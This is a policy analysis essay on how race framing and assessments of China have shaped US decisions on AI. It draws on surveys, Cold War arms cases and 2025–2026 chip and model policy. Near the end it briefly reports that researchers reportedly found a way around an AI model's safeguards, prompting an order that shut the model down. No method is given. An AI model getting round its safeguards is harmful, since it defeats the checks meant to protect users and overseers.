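Most voters still choose safety when a pollster says that the United States could lose its lead as a result. In *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, Swartz reports an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters, most of whom wanted stricter rules even if China might take the lead. In a survey by the same firm a year earlier, most voters wanted to slow China's AI development, so some voters may want both export controls and safety rules.

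A RAND survey of 2,000 adults in March and April 2025 shows how the same public can seem to support opposite policies. On a ten-point scale, 72 percent rated American leadership in AI at 6 or higher. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concludes that the public broadly shares the White House's view of a competitive race. But *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports that when people were also asked whom they would trust to manage advanced AI, the most common answer was "none of the above." Of those who chose an institution, more than half preferred a multinational or a public-private partnership.

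People who were more worried about Chinese leadership were more likely to trust the US government with advanced AI. Each extra point of worry was associated with about 14 percent higher odds of choosing the government over "none of the above", but worry was not significantly associated with choosing a multinational partnership. If worry prompted by a speech works the same way, it would increase trust in the US government without turning people against international oversight. But the survey can't show which attitude came first.

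Polls like these may overstate how much speed people would give up, because respondents lose nothing by saying yes to slower technology. They also state both sides of the trade-off, which a politician talking about a race seldom does. Answers can also depend heavily on the alternatives offered. When the AI Policy Institute asked about local data centers, 57 percent chose a ban over data centers without AI rules, but only 38 percent chose the same ban over data centers with guardrails. Race framing might similarly leave people to choose between winning and losing when they would have preferred a slower pace if offered it.

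### How officials and the press talk

Public attitudes can influence officials. Experiments on other security questions have found that military officers are more reluctant to recommend force when the public opposes it. But officials also hear about AI from companies, colleagues and the press, and researchers know more about what officials hear than about how they respond.

*Mainframes*, a 2020 paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined who described AI as a competition and why. In the United States, the people who most often did so to spur others to action came from technology companies, the Senate and the Defense Department. Both that use and criticism of the idea were more common in *Defense One*, which publishes opinion as well as news, than in Reuters reports. For a sequel, CSET searched more than seven million articles from 2012 to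 2020 for four frames: competition, killer robots, an economic gold rush and a world without work. Competition was the most common of these, but the researchers chose the four, so the result doesn't show that competition dominated all coverage of AI.

Company representatives later used similar language in Congress. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyzes Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024 and identifies "AI nationalism" as a recurring theme. The theme centers on the belief that American companies do necessary work by building technology that promotes the country's culture, values and interests.

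Politicians in both parties use the race to argue for many different plans, according to Roll Call's *Winning the AI arms race holds appeal for both parties* (2026). Republicans often use it to call for less regulation. At a hearing on permits for broadband networks, Representative Brett Guthrie compared how fast China and the United States had built high-speed rail. Mentioning China may help a policy pass even if it doesn't decide which policy a politician wants. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer of an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." That is an insider's impression, and nobody has counted the proposals that mentioned China and failed.

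Surveys of officials are rare. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) asked local American policymakers about the effects and regulation of AI in 2022 and again in 2023, but they did not test whether a message about China changed the answers.

### Players in a simulated race

Strategy games show people making decisions under rivalry, which a survey can't do. In Intelligence Rising, first developed in 2018, participants play governments and technology companies in conditions resembling a race to advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on the recollections of three senior facilitators who had overseen 43 games over four years. They recalled that races tended to be destabilizing and that cooperation between countries was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. Players often reached international agreements, but these did not always hold.

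The agreements suggest that people who know they are in a race can still negotiate. But every game included a race, so there is no comparison group without one. The evidence also comes from the facilitators' memories and judgment. One purpose of the game is to make players aware of catastrophic risks, and players who have just heard about them may cooperate more readily than officials would.

### An experiment on officials

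No published study appears to isolate how a careful assessment, as opposed to a slogan, affects officials or experts. In its report, GovAI called for research on how factual, non-exaggerated information about American and Chinese AI affects public opinion. Such information might calm people as easily as alarm them. In the 2025 Gallup survey, only 12 percent of Americans thought their country was moving ahead of others in AI and 22 percent thought it was falling behind, although the United States had far more compute than China.

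A good experiment would randomly divide officials who work on AI into five groups. One group would read a neutral description of AI that mentions no rival. The other four would read an accurate assessment of the United States and China. For two of these groups, the assessment would stress the large American lead in compute, and for the other two, the small American lead in models. One group in each pair would also read that whoever gets there first wins. Comparing the groups would separate the effects of that slogan, the assessment and a narrow gap.

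The researchers would first ask the officials how close they think China is, how bad second place would be and whether China would keep an agreement. The officials would then decide how many weeks to test a model before release and whether to accept a limit that also bound China. The researchers would ask again a month later to see whether any effect lasted.

Finding enough officials would be difficult. The researchers would need about 385 officials in each group, or more than 1,900 in all, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in support for a policy from 50 to 60 percent. Detecting a rise to 70 percent would require about 90 in each group.

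Officials also make decisions together, and colleagues might correct or amplify one person's reaction. Researchers could study this by running a series of strategy games, giving players a race briefing in half of the games and a careful assessment in the other half. But each game would count as a single observation, and even with 43 games, researchers could reliably detect only differences of about 40 percentage points or more.

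## What did governments do with assessments of a rival before AI?

Nobody has run such an experiment on officials, but the table compares what American officials did in four cases after studying a rival. None of the documents behind these cases was a true net assessment. Only AirSea Battle, a concept for fighting an opponent such as China, drew on the Office of Net Assessment, which opened after the other three decisions.

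| Case | Kind of document | Was it right? | Who used it | Pace afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile gap, 1957–1961 | Intelligence estimates | No | Journalists and John F. Kennedy's campaign | More missiles, but lower total spending on nuclear forces |
| Biological weapons, 1969 | Policy review | Probably, about American needs | President Nixon | American program ended, Soviet program grew |
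| Arms limits, 1972 | Advice to negotiators | Partly | Nixon and his advisers | Fewer new launchers allowed, many more warheads |
| AirSea Battle, 2009–2013 | Military concept based partly on war games | Untested | Navy and Air Force | Spending priorities shifted while budgets shrank |

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and within weeks it launched Sputnik. American intelligence agencies responded with a special estimate that the Soviet missile program had "an extremely high priority" and might be a crash effort. The CIA (1975) dates the controversy from that estimate.

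The columnist Joseph Alsop, who coined the phrase "missile gap", later described the fear behind it in a comment printed with *Is There A Strategic Arms Race? (II)* (Wohlstetter, 1974). Analysts first estimated what the Soviet Union was able to build, which was about 150 ICBMs by 1961. That would have given Moscow three missiles for each target, because American nuclear forces presented only about 50. From 1958 the analysts gradually shifted to estimating what Soviet leaders intended to build, and most became less worried. By Alsop's count, about 30 percent still feared a gap in October 1960.

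The missile gap favored the United States. In September 1961 a new estimate credited the Soviet Union with no more than 25 ICBMs, according to the encyclopedia article *Missile gap*. Daniel Ellsberg, a former RAND analyst, wrote that the Soviets had four ICBMs and the United States about forty, in a memoir quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022). Day's *Of myths and missiles* says that definitive proof came only from a satellite mission in late 1961.

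The comparison behind the missile gap alarm was much narrower than a net assessment. According to the CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?*, it set the ICBMs that the United States then planned against "reasonable, although erroneous" estimates of future Soviet ones. It therefore missed the medium-range missiles that the Soviets were building instead, which threatened Europe. In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?*, the nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter (1974) found that American officials had underestimated these missiles by about as much as they had overestimated ICBMs. He blamed the mistake on ethnocentrism, since Americans had assumed that the Soviets would give priority to attacking America.

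Eisenhower and Kennedy responded differently to the same estimates. President Eisenhower kept his limits on the defense budget and, Alsop complained, did very little about the supposed gap. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960 and won. The CIA's *Intelligence Aspects of the "Missile Gap"* (1968), a talking paper, argues that the estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it. It blames both the surge in Soviet missile and space launches and public comparisons of Soviet and American programs. The agency had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but Eisenhower's limited response supports it.

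Most of the American missile buildup came after the missile gap had proved false. Whether the United States was racing in the 1960s depends on whether one counts missiles or spending. It went from about forty ICBMs in 1961 to 1,054 in 1967. By Wohlstetter's figures, its total number of nuclear warheads for strategic attack and defense peaked in 1964, about 30 percent above the 1960 level. Yet its inflation-adjusted spending on these forces fell by an average of 8 percent a year from 1961 to 1974, because it retired old weapons, including hundreds of bombers, as it bought new missiles.

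Officials had stopped believing in a present missile gap but expected a large Soviet force later, so the continued buildup does not necessarily mean that they ignored the correction. In February 1962, a few months after the satellite proof, the Defense Department predicted that the Soviet Union would have between 350 and 650 ICBMs by mid-1967. The actual number was about 570. Nobody can tell from these numbers how many of those missiles the Soviets built in response to the American buildup.

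Alsop thought Eisenhower had been wrong even though the missile gap turned out not to exist. He argued that a 30 percent chance of national destruction justifies an expensive insurance policy, just as a much smaller chance of fire justifies insuring a house. The comparison is flawed because new missiles may frighten a rival into building more of its own, while fire insurance doesn't make a fire more likely.

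### Do false alarms usually start races?

Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl, who wrote the *Bulletin* article, believe that leading American experts have twice wrongly thought they were in a race, sprinted and later regretted it, once over the missile gap and once over the atomic bomb. Many of the scientists who pressed for the Manhattan Project feared that Germany would build the bomb first. But Hitler decided against a crash program in June 1942 because his advisers expected it to take three or four years and Germany needed the materials and workers elsewhere.

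Belfield and Ruhl argue that the Manhattan Project and the ICBM program both produced dangerous weapons sooner than necessary. The Manhattan Project also gave Soviet spies something to steal, and ICBMs left presidents only minutes to respond to a warning of attack. Belfield and Ruhl think better intelligence could have prevented or delayed both programs. They therefore object to careless claims about a race but not to studying rivals, since a more accurate assessment is the remedy for a false alarm.

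They also accept that some sprints are not mistaken, and that the scientists, given what they knew then, were right to push for the bomb in 1942. Their case about ICBMs is weaker than their case about the bomb, because the American rocket program was already under way in the mid-1950s and the alarm could at most have sped it up. Both programs continued after their original justification had gone. The United States first tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, although it was still at war with Japan. So better intelligence has to arrive before a program acquires other reasons to exist.

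Wohlstetter tested the broader belief that the United States regularly overestimated Soviet forces and then built too much in response. He collected all 51 long-range forecasts of Soviet missile and bomber numbers that appeared in the defense secretary's annual statements from 1962 to 1971 and could be checked by 1972. Each forecast gave a low and a high figure, and he compared their midpoint with the number the Soviets deployed.

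| Soviet weapon | Forecasts | Midpoint was too high | Average midpoint as a share of the real number |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | 11 | 0 | 67% |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 15 | 1 | 74% |
| Heavy bombers | 14 | 1 | 91% |
| Medium bombers | 11 | 0 | 77% |

Even the high figures exceeded the real number only 9 times out of 51. The errors look worse if one counts only the missiles that the Soviets began after each forecast. By that measure, the Soviets added three times as many ICBMs and twice as many submarine-launched missiles as the midpoint forecasts had predicted. Wohlstetter thought that embarrassment over the missile gap had pushed forecasters to the opposite extreme. Many Americans also believed that a couple of hundred missiles were enough to deter an attack and assumed the Soviets agreed.

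He also argued that overestimating a rival need not lead to a buildup. Robert McNamara, defense secretary for most of the 1960s, decided against a large missile defense for American cities because he judged that the Soviets had, or could build, enough missiles to overwhelm it. In the 1950s, the United States spent heavily on air defenses partly because planners underestimated how soon Soviet missiles would make them useless.

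In replies that *Foreign Policy* printed with Wohlstetter's second article, Morton Halperin and Jeremy Stone, two supporters of arms control, objected that he had counted launchers and bombers but ignored forecasts of missile accuracy, missile defenses and Chinese forces. This was an important gap in the evidence, because many of those forecasts had been too high. In 1967, for example, McNamara's department assumed in its planning that missile defenses would surround major Soviet cities by the early 1970s, but the Soviets never extended them beyond Moscow.

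Paul Nitze, a former Pentagon official who was broadly sympathetic to Wohlstetter, recalled a forecast that the Soviets would deploy about 2,000 long-range interceptors and 6,000 to 8,000 short-range ones. By 1974 they had deployed fewer than 100 long-range interceptors and no short-range ones. The forecast was one reason the United States equipped each of its new missiles with several warheads that could strike different targets. These warheads, known as *MIRVs*, were meant to overwhelm Soviet defenses.

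This is a better example than the missile gap of a false alarm driving a buildup, because Nitze had little reason to help Wohlstetter's critics. But he added that the forecast had been reasonable, since the Soviets had tested such a defense. He said they gave it up because it would not have stopped the American MIRVs. If so, the forecast turned out false partly because the United States acted on it, which means a failed forecast is not always a false alarm.

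Wohlstetter therefore refuted the claim that American officials always overestimated the Soviets, but he did not show that their overestimates were harmless. In *Is There A (New) Strategic Arms Race?*, Trachtenberg (2020) writes that Wohlstetter showed the United States did not instigate an arms race, which goes further than the data allow. Trachtenberg, a former Pentagon official, wrote during a new dispute over nuclear modernization. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), where he is vice president, complains that supporters of restraint still rely on the lockstep theory of arms races that Marshall rejected.

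### Giving up biological weapons

*President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Tucker and Mahan, 2009) reports that the United States and the Soviet Union both had advanced biological weapons by the late 1960s. In 1969 Defense Secretary Melvin Laird sent a memo asking for an immediate review of the American programs, and Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, recommended in another memo that the president order one (U.S. State Department, *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*). In November Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and keep only defensive research.

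This policy review asked whether the United States needed biological weapons, not who was ahead. The country had thousands of nuclear warheads, so it could deter a biological attack without biological weapons of its own. Giving them up therefore carried little risk, and the United States never had to reverse the decision.

The decision also had a competitive side. Secret American field trials had shown that biological weapons could kill on a huge scale. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* suggests that Nixon nevertheless wanted other countries to think them useless, because planners feared that poor countries would adopt them as a cheap substitute for nuclear weapons. Few countries could afford a nuclear arsenal, so discouraging the cheaper alternative would help the United States keep its advantage. The article cites criticism of American herbicide use in Vietnam as another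 likely motive.

The Soviet Union did not follow the American example. It signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, then secretly built up a far larger program, which Russia's president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. Critics of arms control can fairly cite this as proof that one side's restraint does not guarantee the other's. But it is poor evidence that the restraint was a mistake, because keeping the American weapons would not obviously have stopped the Soviet program, and the nuclear deterrent remained in place. The convention's main weakness was that it did not provide for inspections, and a weapons laboratory can look much like a vaccine laboratory.

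### Arms limits as a form of competition

In May 1972 Nixon signed two agreements in Moscow that came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). One froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years, and the other restricted missile defenses. Missile silos, unlike biological laboratories, are visible to satellites, and Wohlstetter thought the agreements would have been unworkable without such surveillance.

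Maurer, a historian, uses newly opened archives to argue that American leaders saw SALT partly as a way to steer the competition toward areas where the United States had an advantage. Most accounts treat it as an attempt at cooperation. In his account, Nixon, Kissinger and Laird balanced their competitive aims against those of officials who wanted cooperation, and still gave Congress a coherent rationale. The freeze on launchers fits this reading, because the Soviets were adding launchers quickly, while the United States led in MIRVs, which the agreements didn't limit.

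*Negotiating from Weakness, 1969–1975*, a chapter in a biography of Nitze, gives a less strategic explanation, which is that Nixon and Kissinger wanted a deal in time for the 1972 election and did not care about its details. Both accounts can be partly true, since a president may want a deal for electoral reasons and leave the details to officials who think about advantage. Talk of advantage was also useful for winning over skeptics in the Pentagon and Congress, so its appearance in the archives does not prove that it decided the outcome.

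The limits redirected the competition more than they slowed it. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, a study of SALT and MIRVs, concludes that the agreement on launchers spurred the arms race and led to a sizable buildup. The new restrictions on missile defenses removed the main argument for MIRVs, but the United States kept deploying them. By the mid-1970s, its ICBMs carried about 2,200 warheads, according to *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig 2008).

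The American advantage did not last. The Soviet Union deployed its first missile with MIRVs in 1974 and was soon adding about 500 ICBM warheads a year. At that rate it would have added 5,000 in a decade, but some Americans projected that it would have as many as 14,000 in total by the mid-1980s. American officials came to see the Soviet ICBM force as a growing threat, although the United States still had more strategic warheads overall. Because they had left MIRVs out of the agreement while the United States was ahead, the agreement did not limit Soviet MIRVs.

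Defenders of competitive analysis can cite SALT as evidence that officials who think in terms of advantage can still sign an agreement with a rival. But such an agreement may leave out the weapons that matter most, because a country that expects to stay ahead has little reason to limit its best technology. By the time it wants a limit, the rival may have caught up.

### AirSea Battle

AirSea Battle is the clearest example of how the Office of Net Assessment influenced policy. In the early and mid-1990s, the office began running war games about weapons that could keep American forces away from an enemy's coast, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. China was buying such weapons, including anti-ship missiles and quiet submarines. These weapons threatened the aircraft carriers and the fixed bases in places such as Japan and Guam that American power in the region depended on.

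In *Who Authorized Preparations for War with China?* (2013), the sociologist Amitai Etzioni reports that an Air Force war game in October 2008, which Marshall's office partly funded, convinced others in the Pentagon that they had to prepare for a stronger China. With Marshall's guidance, Defense Secretary Robert Gates told the services to begin work, and in September 2009 the heads of the Navy and Air Force signed a classified agreement. The Pentagon endorsed AirSea Battle in its 2010 defense review and gave it its own office in 2011.

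The diagnosis thus took about fifteen years to become policy. It spread through people at least as much as through documents. Jan van Tol, lead author of CSBA's 2010 report on AirSea Battle (van Tol and Gunzinger), had twice been Marshall's military assistant. The Washington Times (2011) reported that Michael Pillsbury, who had worked for Marshall, helped change how the services ran war games about China.

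Air-Sea Battle drew little attention during the worst fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan, according to a *Washington Post* report by Greg Jaffe excerpted in Small Wars Journal's *Air-Sea Battle and the Office of Net Assessment* (2012). Military leaders turned to Marshall's office for ideas once defense budgets were falling and the White House wanted a shift toward Asia. The Navy and Air Force had a lot to gain from a war plan built around ships and aircraft. Other people's interests probably determined when the office's diagnosis was used.

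Under the concept, American forces would first disable China's missile launchers, radars and command posts, some of them on the mainland, and then move ships and aircraft into the region. Critics worried that Chinese leaders might mistake such strikes for an attack on their nuclear weapons and use those weapons before losing them. RAND's *Escalation Cause* (2013) warned in its subtitle that the strategy "Could Trigger War with China."

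Etzioni's main complaint was about who had decided to adopt AirSea Battle. He searched four books on the Obama administration's foreign policy and found no sign that the White House had compared it with less provocative plans, such as a distant naval blockade. Congress had asked for a report on the concept's costs but had not received one by April 2013. However, books by journalists and former officials are unlikely to describe a classified review. Etzioni also acknowledged that two defense secretaries, both civilians, had approved the concept.

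AirSea Battle's effect on the pace of military spending is hard to isolate. In the 2013 budget, funding fell by 8.9 percent for the Army, 5.8 percent for the Air Force, and 4.3 percent for the Navy and Marines, so the services that the concept favored received a larger share of a smaller total. The heads of the Navy and Air Force credited it with new investments in areas such as missile defense and anti-submarine warfare, but the Pentagon would have bought many of the same weapons without it.

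Etzioni expected China to respond to AirSea Battle by building up its military faster, and quoted a Chinese colonel who said that the military would be "forced to develop anti-AirSea Battle." But since the early 1990s, China had been acquiring the weapons that worried American planners. A later increase could be a reaction to AirSea Battle or a continuation of that program, and Etzioni had no way to tell which in 2013. The National Interest's *Don't Sweat AirSea Battle* defended the concept against Etzioni and other critics, and argued that preserving the American-led international order would cost money in any case.

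Barry Posen, a political scientist at MIT, told Jaffe an old joke that Marshall's office should be called the "Office of Threat Inflation." In the full article, reposted as *Planning the next war*, Posen accused the office of persuading others to act as if the worst case were inevitable. Marshall replied that considering worst cases was the Pentagon's job. Both could be right, because an office can study an unlikely war responsibly and a military service that wants new aircraft can then cite the study as if the war were coming.

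Etzioni's alternative shows that an assessment of Chinese strength can support a different policy. *Air-Sea Battle* (Etzioni, 2013) proposes that the United States and China accept verifiable limits on anti-ship, space and cyber weapons and treat China's neighbors as neutral. Etzioni could propose this without denying that China's missiles threatened American carriers. He disagreed with the Pentagon about what China wanted, which no one can learn from war games about missiles and carriers.

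### The cases nobody hears about

Famous cases are a biased sample. Suppose an office writes 40 assessments, of which four lead to rushed programs and 36 change nothing or persuade officials to wait. A historian who starts with the rushed programs will find an alarming assessment behind each one and may conclude that assessments cause races, even though only one in ten did. Belfield and Ruhl chose the missile gap and the German bomb as examples of mistaken assessments, so they show that false alarms can lead to rushed programs but not how often they do.

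Wohlstetter avoided part of this problem by taking every forecast of a certain kind, but he could use only what the government had released. Halperin and Stone complained that the government had declassified the numbers that helped his argument and withheld other parts of the same statements, and they filed a request for the rest. They also warned that officials could make a small threat look large by choosing which secrets to disclose. If so, the classified forecasts would be poor evidence of the fears that influenced Congress.

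Secrecy can also keep a mistake from being corrected. Belfield and Ruhl note that the government kept the real number of Soviet missiles secret for years and that officials had sidelined doubts from the Army and Navy. Wohlstetter blamed secrecy for the opposite error, complaining that it had let people who believed in constant overestimates avoid checking whether they were right. Of the three Cold War studies of the lockstep theory that War on the Rocks recommends, two were highly classified.

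The bias is probably greatest for the Office of Net Assessment, because it wrote for so few readers. If one of its studies persuaded a defense secretary not to buy a weapon, the decision would leave no contract and perhaps no public record. Missing records would hide some of the restraint that defenders of competitive analysis hope for, as well as any study that led a secretary to turn down an arms agreement before anyone outside the Pentagon knew one was possible.

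## How has Washington used assessments of China's AI?

American officials have argued about Chinese AI largely in public since 2022, so it is easier to compare their claims with their decisions than it is for Cold War officials. An assessment shaped a decision if it came first and officials would probably have chosen differently without it. It justified a decision if officials already wanted the policy for other reasons. Officials ignored an assessment if they did something it gave them reason not to do. The table classifies seven cases this way.

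| Case | Claim about China | Role of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Chip controls, October 2022 | It is determined to overtake the United States in technology | Shaped the decision |
| Proposed AGI program, November 2024 | It is racing to AGI | Justified the proposal, with little evidence |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | It is competing for global dominance in AI | Justified policies that Trump already wanted |
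| Easier chip sales, January 2026 | It aims to lead the world in AI by 2030 | Largely ignored |
| Model shutdown, June 2026 | None made public | No visible role |
| Refusal to slow down, September 2026 | It will pass the United States if Americans pause | Justified an existing position |
| Export rule, November 2026 | Its companies rent American chips abroad | Shaped the content but not the timing |

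### The chip controls of October 2022

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, set a new aim for export controls in a speech on September 16, 2022 (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). The United States had previously used a "sliding scale", under which it needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead in certain key technologies. Sullivan said this was no longer enough and that the country had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips. Three weeks later, the government restricted China's access to advanced chips and the tools for making them.

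Sullivan described a competitor "determined to overtake U.S. technological leadership", which plainly meant China, and said it would spend almost without limit. He gave no figures to support this. As evidence that controls could work, he cited Russia, which sanctions had reduced to using dishwasher chips in military equipment. But Russia makes few chips of its own, so its difficulties are weak evidence of how controls would affect a country that could build a large chip industry.

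Even so, the controls look more like a competitive strategy than a slogan. Sullivan suggested that 80 percent of the country's success might depend on 20 percent of its technologies and chose to concentrate on those, much as Marshall had advised leading in fewer fields. The controls also exploited China's dependence on advanced chips and chip-making tools, whose supply the United States and its allies dominated.

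Tarun Chhabra coordinated technology policy on Biden's National Security Council and now heads national security policy at Anthropic. In a 2025 ChinaTalk interview, *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, he recalled that language models and their likely progress had been a big focus of the chip export controls. But he said people most easily understood the point that the same chips go into computers for designing nuclear weapons. That was true, he said, but not on a scale that export controls would really affect.

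If Chhabra remembers correctly, a forecast about AI shaped the decision, while officials explained it with a simpler claim about weapons. Public excitement about ChatGPT can't have prompted the controls, which came almost two months before its release. But Chhabra was describing events from three years earlier, and his current employer favors strict controls.

Paul Triolo gives a more critical account of the chip export controls in The Cairo Review. He traces them to researchers who wanted to govern AI by restricting compute and to policymakers who had become interested in technological choke points. He says former staff of CSET, the Georgetown research center, then promoted these ideas inside the White House and the Commerce Department. Triolo complains that nobody consulted a broad enough group of people who understood China or the chip industry.

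Triolo's account is compatible with the view that an assessment shaped the decision, but it suggests that the assessment was too narrow because it paid little attention to the damage to the chip industry or to Chinese retaliation, which by May 2025 included bans on critical minerals. Lobbying by chipmakers can't explain the controls, which reduced their sales. Triolo describes OpenAI and Anthropic as driving the policy only as the later measures accumulated.

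Triolo and Chhabra also disagree about Chinese AI companies' ties to the military. Triolo says the companies building China's most advanced models are civilian and have little or no connection with the military. Chhabra argues that no Chinese technology company has resisted the security services since Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, disappeared from public view. Both may be right, because Triolo is describing what the companies do now and Chhabra is describing what Beijing could make them do.

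Sullivan's aim makes the American lead hard to use as a guide to restraint. A government can check whether it is two generations ahead and relax if it is, but it can never be sure that its lead is as large as possible. Chhabra defends the change by pointing out that the Western allies had no two-generation rule during the Cold War. The idea became popular after the Soviet collapse, when they no longer faced a major rival that was preparing to fight them. That explains why Washington dropped the old limit, but not why it set no new one. Still, Sullivan was talking about chips, and a government can deny chips to a rival without making its own AI companies hurry.

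### A Manhattan Project for AGI

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, went much further. The first recommendation in its annual report was that Congress establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. It wanted the government to support the effort with multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-center companies.

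The commission's proposal for a new Manhattan Project to reach AGI first was race framing in the strict sense, and it needed evidence that China was racing too. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that it was. The commission's report described Chinese investment in AI and its military uses, but it did not identify a government program to reach AGI first. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found that China's leaders had not made AGI a national priority. A false alarm about Germany had also helped start the original Manhattan Project, which made the comparison awkward.

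Helberg also advised the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to the government, but one member's interests can't explain a whole commission's recommendation. The commission's purpose may explain more. Congress created it to examine the security risks of economic ties with China, so its members had more reason to report an alarming possibility than to report that Beijing was not racing. A year later, Congress settled for a much smaller measure, a Pentagon committee to study AGI.

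### DeepSeek and the AI Action Plan

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on January 20, 2025, and American technology shares fell sharply a week later. President Trump called the release a wake-up call for American industry.

People on both sides of the argument over export controls found support in R1. Triolo took it as proof that Chinese companies could build advanced models despite the controls. According to Chhabra, Dario Amodei drew the opposite lesson, because China had the engineers, the electricity and the money, and lacked only the chips. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thought people had overhyped DeepSeek but said it might become a closer competitor with enough compute. R1 alone couldn't settle the argument, because nobody knew how well DeepSeek would have done with more chips.

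In April 2025 the administration banned exports of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to comply with earlier controls. The H20 is useful for running finished models, and reasoning models need a lot of compute to answer questions. The timing suggests that DeepSeek influenced the ban, but any influence was brief, since the administration agreed in July to allow sales again.

Congress responded more narrowly. The annual defense act for 2026 barred the Pentagon from using AI from DeepSeek or its parent company, High Flyer, with case-by-case exceptions for purposes such as research, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The act also called for guidelines requiring intelligence agencies to remove DeepSeek from their systems. A development in Chinese AI clearly led to both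 measures, but neither gives American companies a reason to develop AI faster.

The administration published its AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*, on July 23, 2025. The plan assumed, with little argument, that there was a race for global dominance. Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* lists three orders that Trump issued with it. One sped up the construction of data centers, and another promoted exports of American AI. The third, which has no obvious connection with China, told federal agencies to buy only language models that put accuracy, objectivity and ideological neutrality first.

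Trump had also begun to deregulate AI before DeepSeek gave him a new reason to. During the 2024 campaign he promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, and he did so on the day he took office, the same day DeepSeek released R1. Domestic politics explains that decision better than any assessment of China does.

The plan made some room for safety, even though its title refers to a race. According to the list of sections on Chiang's website, one covers secure design and another covers the government's ability to respond to AI incidents. Others cover enforcing chip controls and countering Chinese influence in international bodies.

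### Chips and rare earths

In their annual unclassified threat assessment, published in March 2025, U.S. intelligence agencies judged that China had a national strategy to become the world's most influential AI power by 2030. Over the next ten months, the government loosened controls in two important ways, though anyone using the assessment to predict policy would have expected it to tighten them.

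The first was part of a trade deal. In September 2025, the Commerce Department had expanded its export restrictions to cover companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklist. After Trump met the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in South Korea, the department suspended the expansion for a year. In exchange, China agreed to suspend new export controls on rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*.

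Then, in January 2026, the Commerce Department made it easier to sell China the H200, a far more powerful chip than the H20. The department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, issued *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), under which officials would judge each application on its merits instead of presuming that they should refuse it. An outside laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States, and buyers must screen the people who use the chips remotely.

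Trade bargaining clearly explains the first decision. The second fits a different assessment of China, the view that selling it American chips keeps it dependent and gives Washington leverage. Chhabra rejects this view because China has repeatedly bought a technology only until it could make its own, then pushed out the American seller. Officials who believed in leverage were still acting on an assessment of China, but they had chosen a more comfortable theory over the intelligence agencies' warning.

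The next threat assessment came out in March 2026, two months after the H200 rule, and does not seem to have changed the rule. In December, Rhodium Group still treated withdrawing H200 licenses as something a stricter government might do. Annual threat assessments are also a poor guide to whether the United States is far enough ahead to wait. American intelligence agencies can judge what China wants, but they study foreign countries and generally leave the assessment of American strengths to others.

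### The Pentagon's committee on AGI

Congress has asked the Pentagon for something closer to a net assessment. In the 2026 defense act, it required the Pentagon to form an AI Futures Steering Committee by April 1, 2026. The committee must forecast the path toward AGI, study how advanced AI would affect military operations and propose ways to control its risks (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). It must also examine how far rivals might get with AI, including whether they are pursuing AGI. That would test the commission's 2024 claim, which it made without much evidence.

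The committee may not have the means to do this well. Congress gave it no staff or money of its own and only required it to meet once every three months, so it might meet three or four times before its report is due on January 31, 2027. Its chairs are the deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who might delegate the work to people with less authority. In March, Senator Jim Banks asked for a briefing on its plans and suggested topics related to competition with China. As of June 30, no public document showed that the Pentagon had set up the committee, though the law didn't require an announcement.

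Defense Secretary Hegseth had already set a direction on January 9, 2026, when he issued an AI strategy memo that included the line "speed wins". If the committee reports on time, its findings will come more than a year after the strategy they could have informed. Congress was less certain than Hegseth about the value of speed. In the same defense act, it directed the Pentagon to weigh the drawbacks of slowing development against the benefits of lower risk when setting security requirements for AI contractors.

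### Eighteen days in June

The administration's most drastic act of restraint came on June 12, 2026, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a license to provide two of its leading models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by shutting both models down for everyone. Public access to Fable 5 returned on June 30, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026).

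China played no visible part in this decision. Anthropic said Lutnick's letter gave no specifics about the security concern, and the order treated British users the same as Chinese ones. Rasser describes a hurried 24 hours after Amazon's security researchers reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. In late July it was still unclear whether anyone outside Amazon had confirmed the finding.

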